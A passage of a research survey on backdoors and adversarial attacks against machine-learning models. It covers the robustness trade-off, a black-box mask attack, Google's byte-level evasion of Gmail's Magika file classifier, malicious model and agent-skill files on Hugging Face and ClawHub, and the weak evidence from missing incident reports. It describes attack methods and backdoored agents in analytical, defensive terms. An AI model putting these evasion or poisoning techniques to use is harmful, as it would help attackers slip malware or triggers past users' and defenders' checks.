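| Blended cartoon | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Slight warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Different pattern for each picture | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A defender who tested these models with the original trigger would have concluded that the repair had worked. Fine-tuning on the new patterns with correct labels didn't help much either. In most cases, a new search found other patterns that worked about as well.

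Whether the new patterns use the backdoor at all is less clear. Abad and colleagues compute a separate pattern for each picture, with full access to the weights, so the patterns are targeted adversarial examples by the usual definition. An ordinary targeted attack, without the second term, reached the target label on 98.2% of pictures for the white-square backdoor with a budget of 8 levels. Against the backdoor that uses a different pattern for each picture, it reached the target label on only 22.3%. Abad and colleagues report no targeted attack on a clean model for comparison, and an attacker with the weights of an undefended classifier can often reach any label. The planted triggers had no effect on clean models, but this doesn't rule out other patterns of the kind Tao and colleagues found.

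Abad and colleagues point out that the new patterns move the features in the backdoor's direction. But the attack maximises that movement, so observing it is not independent evidence. A single new pattern that worked on many pictures would be much more convincing, but they leave that to future work.

### Does resisting one attack invite the other?

Adversarial training, which trains a network on correctly labelled adversarial examples, is one of the few defences against such examples that have remained effective. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that this training can make a network easier to backdoor.

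They trained pairs of networks with the same design on the same poisoned data, one normally and one with adversarial training. In a simple clean-label attack, they poisoned 5% of the training examples by adding a small sticker to pictures of the target class. The sticker was 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under adversarial attack | Backdoor success |
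|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The effect was even larger when Weng and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data. The backdoor then succeeded 15.2% of the time after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training. A defence with a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations also raised backdoor success on MNIST, from 36.3% to 92.4%.

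According to Weng and colleagues, adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint, fragile patterns and rely on features that people can also see. A sticker is such a feature, and in the poisoned data it always appears with the target label. This explanation fits what is known about clean-label attacks, in which Turner and colleagues perturbed training pictures to make networks rely on the trigger. Adversarial training also perturbs the training pictures, so it may help the attacker in a similar way.

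The explanation is incomplete, because a fainter trigger also became more effective. When Weng and colleagues removed the blue from a small area instead of adding a sticker, adversarial training raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%.

The trade-off also affects defences against backdoors. Two methods for finding poisoned examples before training caught 81.6% and 100% of them on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, but about half with adversarial training. A method that reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it worked better with adversarial training. After this repair, a complex watermark trigger on ImageNet still succeeded 39.8% of the time with ordinary training and 4.0% with adversarial training. However, the poisoned examples had wrong labels in the ordinary training tests and correct labels in the adversarial ones, so the labels could explain part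 of either difference.

Niu and colleagues use adversarial examples to erase backdoors. They make adversarial examples for a backdoored model from a small separate set of pictures, then fine-tune the model on those examples, labeled correctly. If the examples resemble pictures containing the trigger, as they did in their experiments, the model stops connecting the trigger with the target label. They report better results than with earlier repair methods.

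The two findings are compatible because the adversarial training used different data. Weng and colleagues trained on the poisoned data itself, so the trigger remained a reliable clue throughout. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned on data from which they had removed as much poison as they could, and they agree that adversarial training on poisoned data does not prevent backdoors. Weng and colleagues' result applies to a developer who trains on scraped pictures, and Niu and colleagues' result applies to one who repairs a downloaded model.

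Even in the second situation, the repair can fail. Pang and colleagues retrained their skin-lesion models on adversarial examples and then attacked them again. Ordinary adversarial examples succeeded less than 40% of the time, but the joint attack succeeded close to 80% of the time with a perturbation budget 30 times smaller.

Adversarial training may have another drawback. In the TrojAI results, Reese and colleagues found that clean models wrongly flagged as backdoored by at least half of the teams' detectors tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean models. The pattern didn't appear in every round, and they don't claim that the training caused the false alarms.

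### A "backdoor" that leaves the model alone

Michele Cerreta and Gabriele Costa call the attack in *Everyone's a little bit racist* a black-box backdoor. The attacker has no access to the training data or the weights and can only submit inputs and read the answers. The attacker's goal is to make someone else's classifier do a different task. In the first demonstration, that task is to make a classifier for handwritten digits tell the letters A and B apart.

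The attacker builds a wrapper around the classifier. It adds a fixed mask, which lightens some regions of the picture and darkens others, and then translates the answer, so that "4" means A and "8" means B. A genetic search finds the mask:

1. Create 32 random masks.
2. Add each mask to sample pictures of both letters and submit them all to the classifier.
3. Score each mask by how much confidence the classifier gives to "4" for the As and "8" for the Bs, with a small penalty for complicated masks.
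4. Keep the best masks, make new ones by combining and altering them, and return to step 2.

With the best mask, the classifier identified 96.5% of 2,000 new letters correctly. The choice of labels helped, because an A resembles a 4 and a B resembles an 8, and the classifier might have separated many of the letters without a mask.

In a second, harder demonstration, Cerreta and Costa used a public model that labels pictures as normal or unsafe for work, and searched for masks that would make it sort faces by ethnicity, age or sex. Guessing would be right half the time in each case. The best single masks were right 86% of the time at telling black faces from white ones, but only 65% for age and 66% for sex. In each of 12 runs of the ethnicity task, the search settled on labelling white faces "unsafe", which suggests that the model had learned to associate white faces with that label in its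 ordinary training.

Each mask for the faces took up to 25.6 million queries and about five hours on a home computer with a good graphics card. At the hypothetical price of $1 per thousand queries used earlier, 25.6 million queries would cost $25,600. A commercial service would also have many chances to notice so many near-identical pictures. It is also unclear whether the search was fully black-box. It concentrates on the regions that matter most to the classifier, and the method that Cerreta and Costa cite for finding those regions uses gradients, which an outsider can't compute directly.

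Cerreta and Costa define a backdoor attack as one that gives a model a secondary task for the attacker's benefit, and their attack fits that definition. It doesn't fit the usual definition, because nobody tampers with the model before use. It also has no trigger in the usual sense, since a trigger forces one chosen answer whatever the picture shows, while here the answer has to depend on the face. It isn't a natural backdoor as Tao and colleagues define it either, because the mask does not send most inputs to one label.

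Cerreta and Costa themselves say that the attack activates something already in the model "instead of installing a backdoor". In this report's terms, it is a query attack that searches for a universal perturbation, with an unusual goal. The claim that it is the first backdoor to need no access to training data or weights therefore depends on calling it a backdoor, and is not evidence against the usual view that backdoor attackers have to change the model. The most similar attack is adversarial reprogramming, which Elsayed and colleagues published in 2019. They used an ImageNet classifier's gradients to find a single perturbation that made it recognise handwritten digits, without changing its weights. Their attack would also count as a backdoor if a secondary task were enough to make it one.

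## Evidence from deployed systems and recorded incidents

Researchers carried out almost all the attacks described so far, mostly on models they had built or downloaded. Criminals have other aims, and they attack whole products, in which a neural network may be only one part. The evidence about deployed products is thinner, consisting of a few tests on working systems, some surveys of the people who build them and a few recorded incidents.

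### An attack on Gmail's file classifier

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most detailed tests. With the Gmail team's permission, researchers at Google attacked the system that checks Gmail attachments for malware.

Running the most thorough scanners on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail first looks for signatures of known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. It identifies the type partly with Magika, a neural network that reads the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file. An attacker who makes Magika mistake a PDF for something else can get it sent to the wrong scanner, and so avoid having to fool the PDF scanner, which would be much harder.

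Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail used the same ones. Nasr and colleagues confirmed this by sending files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with that of the public version. So they had white-box access to one part of a commercial service, although the rest was secret.

The attack was tested on 1,130 files, ten of each of the 113 types that Magika recognised. When any byte could be changed, five changes were enough to fool Magika on 90% of files, but many of those changes would have broken the file. A second test, on seven common formats including PDF and ZIP, changed only bytes that the file didn't need. Thirteen changes were then enough to fool Magika on 90% of files, and with no limit on the number of changes, the attack always succeeded.

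Thirteen bytes is less than 1% of what Magika reads. Keeping the change small matters less for malware than for a picture, because malware that still runs can do harm however many bytes the attacker has changed. Nasr and colleagues count bytes mainly to show how fragile the classifier is and to compare defences.

Keeping Magika's weights secret would give it only limited protection against adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues trained new copies of the model that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. Adversarial examples made on one copy by changing ten bytes fooled another copy 35% of the time. This was a large drop from the success rate of a direct attack, considering how similar the networks were. But the rate rose as the attacker trained more surrogate copies, and came close to that of a direct attack.

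Another experiment changed which parts of the file the secret model reads. An attacker with up to 4,096 surrogates could still succeed more than 90% of the time, but the attack now took much more computing, because the attacker had to train thousands of networks before making the first adversarial example.

Adversarial training lowered Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when it used ten-byte changes, and to below 90% when it used fifteen-byte changes. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training covered succeeded almost every time.

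Nasr and colleagues chose a defence that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network processes them. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. One round leaves enough of the original pattern for a network to learn from, while more rounds make the classifier much less accurate. An attacker without the key can't predict how a changed byte will look after scrambling, so changes that fool a surrogate often fail to fool the target.

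| Attacker's knowledge | Bytes changed | Success against the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The target's weights, any byte may change | 5 | 90% |
| The target's weights, the file must still work | 13 | 90% |
| One surrogate of the same design | 10 | 35% |
| 512 surrogates, against the scrambling defence | 50 | 20% |

Even the 20% may overstate how well the attack transfers, because changing many bytes at random also causes some mistakes. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues report that none of their attacks still works there. The defence would not stop an attacker who obtained the key and the weights. An attacker who could send the target enough queries would also do better than one relying on surrogates.

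All these percentages count mistakes by Magika, not malware that reached an inbox. For the whole system, Nasr and colleagues describe one malicious PDF, and several other conditions had to hold:

- Popular antivirus scanners did not already recognise the PDF.
- The file name had no ".pdf" extension, because Gmail appeared to send files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner.
- The file also fooled older file-type tools that follow fixed rules.

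Gmail delivered the file to a second account that the researchers controlled. The file opened normally on a computer running Ubuntu, but other systems might not open a file that has no extension. The description of the test implies but does not state that Gmail had blocked the file before the researchers altered the bytes. It gives no success rate for the system as a whole.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

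Nasr and colleagues presented their attack partly as a reply to a well-known argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). The paper argued that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice use simple tricks, because they choose whichever working method takes the fewest resources, and optimising a perturbation rarely does.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or used gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise web pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data.

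Apruzzese and colleagues examined a sample of 100 of the remaining phishing pages by hand. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the results. Twenty-five pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 cropped something and 16 left out the company's name altogether. Phishers have known tricks like these for decades.

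A page with a blurred logo can count as an adversarial example. The phishing data therefore shows that attackers can make adversarial examples without mathematics, not that such examples are rare in practice. Some attackers may just have copied the logo badly, without trying to fool a neural network, and as Yuan and colleagues point out, only the attackers could say.

A phishing page has to fool people as well as a detector, and crude changes can make it easier for people to spot. In a study by Yuan and colleagues, 470 people spotted ordinary phishing pages less often than real phishing pages that had evaded the detector. But of four simple changes the researchers made themselves, only added typing errors made pages clearly easier to spot. Phishers could therefore improve their pages considerably without computing a gradient.

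Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is mostly useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. The system delays its verdict, so a spammer may not learn which message caused a block, or even that a neural network was involved.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past hidden detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Most papers measure the effort of an attack by counting queries, which leaves out the time people spend deciding what to try.

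The evidence from the incident database is the weakest part of the argument. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), journalists, users and researchers submit the entries, so an attack that nobody recognises will never appear. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients, and that nobody can yet prove whether they do. A finished file or web page doesn't reveal how its maker chose the changes.

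Later papers have repeated the claim more often than they have tested it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, a program that watches a network for break-ins. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't a second search for such attacks. It also gives two reasons to expect few of them. Outsiders normally can't see the detector's weights or query it, and the properties of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely.

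Gmail was different in both respects. Google had published Magika's weights and announced that Gmail used Magika, and anyone with two accounts could test whether a file got through by emailing it from one to the other. Disguising malware usually takes laborious work by an expert, whereas changing a few bytes with a standard method would be quick. Nasr and colleagues therefore argue that this is a real setting in which an attacker should compute gradients.

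This shows that gradients can be useful in practice, but not that criminals use them. Nasr and colleagues carried out the attack as research, and they report no sign that anyone else had tried it. They also accept that an attacker could do without gradients by making random changes and keeping the ones that worked best.

The economic argument may also be getting out of date. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part was engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common mark, not the optimisation. AI agents now do much of this engineering, as they did in Bagchi's attacks. But cheaper engineering also helps attackers who use simple tricks, so it won't necessarily make gradient-based attacks more popular.

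### When a defence is worth its cost

Few attacks also means little reason to pay for defences. In 2025 Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, worked out when a company should accept a less accurate model that resists attack. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it resistant, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. Let $c_a$ be the cost of a successful attack and $c_n$ the cost of an ordinary mistake. If attacks always fool the ordinary model, and fool the resistant one only as often as ordinary inputs do, the resistant model is better when

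$$c_a\,p\,(A - z) > c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is the harm from attacks that the resistant model prevents, and the right side is the harm from its extra mistakes. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the inequality reduces to $pA > z$.

The version of Magika trained against ten-byte changes lost two percentage points of accuracy. If a successful attack did as much harm as an ordinary mistake, this version would be worth using only if more than about 2% of files were attacks. If an attack did 100 times as much harm, one attack in about 5,000 files would be enough. This calculation overstates the resistant model's value, because attackers could still beat it by changing more bytes. It also leaves out the cost of training.

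Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks on machine learning. Several were researchers' demonstrations. In two of the cases, researchers got past commercial security products. They evaded Cylance's antivirus program by adding harmless-looking text to malware, and Proofpoint's spam filter by training a copy of it and then using attacks that worked on the copy.

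The clearest crime on the list was a fraud against a Chinese government tax system that checked identities by face recognition. The attackers used stolen photographs and deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, to pass as other people, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. They imitated the right face rather than perturbing a picture until a model misread it. This fits the pattern Apruzzese and colleagues describe, but also shows that attacks on machine-learning systems can be very profitable.

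### What access outsiders have

It would also help explain the lack of incidents if attackers could rarely get the access that researchers assume. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could see or change in their systems. The table shows the share of all participants whose answers met the requirements of each attack.

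| Attack | Access that outsiders need | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| White-box adversarial example | Submit inputs and see the weights | 4.1% |
| Black-box adversarial example | Submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Backdoor through direct access to training data | Change training data and submit inputs | 4.7% |

On their own, these figures support the usual view that access is a bigger obstacle for backdoors than for adversarial examples, but they cover only direct access to the final training data. Among participants who kept that data closed, about 17% still took more than half of it from public sources, where an outsider might have altered it earlier. And 48.1% of all participants trained someone else's model further, so an attacker who published an altered model might reach them without access to their data.

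Many backdoor papers assume more control over training data than attackers are likely to get. In an earlier review used by Grosse and colleagues, 20 of 32 papers altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, at most 10.7% of participants drew that share of their data from public sources. Attacks that need only a few hundred documents, like those Souly and colleagues tested, fit the survey's findings better.

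Limits on queries were usually either strict or absent:

| Queries an outsider can send | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.6% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| No limit | 15.5% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

An attack that needs 1,000 queries could therefore work on at most about 24% of these systems, while one that needs a few dozen could work on up to 44%. The best attacks that use scores need only dozens of queries, but Grosse and colleagues didn't ask whether outsiders could see scores or only labels.

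Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online groups, and most participants came from Europe or North America. The reported margin of error of about 6% is appropriate only for a random sample. Participants could report only the kinds of access they knew about, so the true exposure may be greater.

The answers date from mid-2023, and a newer survey does little to update them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals and asked about their background and concerns, not about outsiders' access. Respondents with education or work experience in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, but experience with machine learning itself made no clear difference.

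### Poisoning and malware in model files

Data poisoning has happened outside the laboratory. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and within a day users had taught it to post abusive messages. They needed only ordinary accounts. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of about 140 practitioners, describes a less public case in which employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work.

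Neither case was a backdoor, because the damage didn't depend on a trigger. In their review, Raff and colleagues looked for real cases of poisoning by attackers without full knowledge of the system and found none. They excluded Tay because its attackers used no algorithm.

Many news reports of "backdoored models" describe ordinary malware hidden in a model file, not a trigger trained into the network. Some model files can contain program code as well as weights, and the code runs when someone loads the file. The security company Rapid7, for example, describes "backdoored" model files on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, that gave an outsider remote control of the user's computer.

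Attackers don't always need a working model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a March 2026 case in which a file presented as a version of Qwen2, a well-known language model, contained no real weights, only about ten kilobytes of malware that gave an attacker control of the computer running it. The file was downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. The number of victims is unknown because some people who downloaded the file may not have run it.

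In May, Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* (2026) described files disguised as a small set of add-on weights. When loaded, they read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. The site hosting them had marked them as unsafe but still let people download them. The same month, The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and on ClawHub, a site for sharing add-ons for AI agents. Some stole passwords, and others used people's agents to mine cryptocurrency.

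Unlike a backdoor in the weights, this malware acts when the file loads, without waiting for a trigger. Defenders can scan for its code or the connections it makes, or block it completely by using a file format that stores only numbers. These measures would not catch a backdoor in the weights, which consists only of numbers.

An attacker can also combine hidden code with weight tampering. The security training company 8kSec describes Sleepy Pickle, a demonstration by the security firm Trail of Bits in which code hidden in a model file alters the weights as the file loads. The user then has a tampered model, even if the weights in the file were clean.

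Known backdoors in weights come from demonstrations like this, including Microsoft's edits to open-weight models and the poisoning that cost Paxton-Fear less than $100. The malicious files described above include no confirmed case of criminals planting a trained trigger in a model that a victim then used. But they show that criminals already publish fake models and that people download them. An attacker would distribute a backdoored model the same way.

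Criminals may prefer ordinary malware to backdoors because it is simpler and works at once, the reason Apruzzese and colleagues give. But the recorded cases are biased, because scanners look for malicious code and hardly ever for backdoor triggers. Malware would make up most of these cases even if both attacks were equally common.

### Why missing incidents are weak evidence

A successful backdoor gives its victim little reason to report anything. Suppose attackers have planted $N$ backdoors, and each has an independent chance $d$ of becoming publicly known as a backdoor. The chance that nobody has reported any is

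$$P(\text{no reports}) = (1-d)^N$$

If each backdoor's chance of being reported, $d$, is 50%, the chance that five backdoors would all go unreported is only about 3%, so an absence of reports would be good evidence that there were few. If $d$ is 1%, the chance that 100 backdoors would all go unreported is 37%, and it falls to 5% only at about 300 backdoors.

Nobody knows the value of $d$, but it is probably small, because a backdoored model passes ordinary tests and a backdoor causes no incident until the attacker uses it. Even then, the result may look like an ordinary mistake. Three practitioners in the 2022 survey reported evasions of their systems, and in two of those cases the practitioner doubted that the evasion was deliberate.

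The victim then has to find the cause. Detectors exist for some known ways of putting backdoors in weights, such as Zeng and colleagues' edits, so the security company Trend Micro goes too far in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* when it describes such backdoors in general as nearly impossible to spot. But few users run a detector, and a company that finds a backdoor may decide not to disclose it.

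$d$ also depends on what the backdoor does. If it makes an agent delete files or send out passwords, people will investigate the damage and may trace it to the model, whereas a backdoor that lets a few banned pictures past a filter may leave nothing to investigate. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against widespread destructive backdoors than against widespread ones that do little visible damage.
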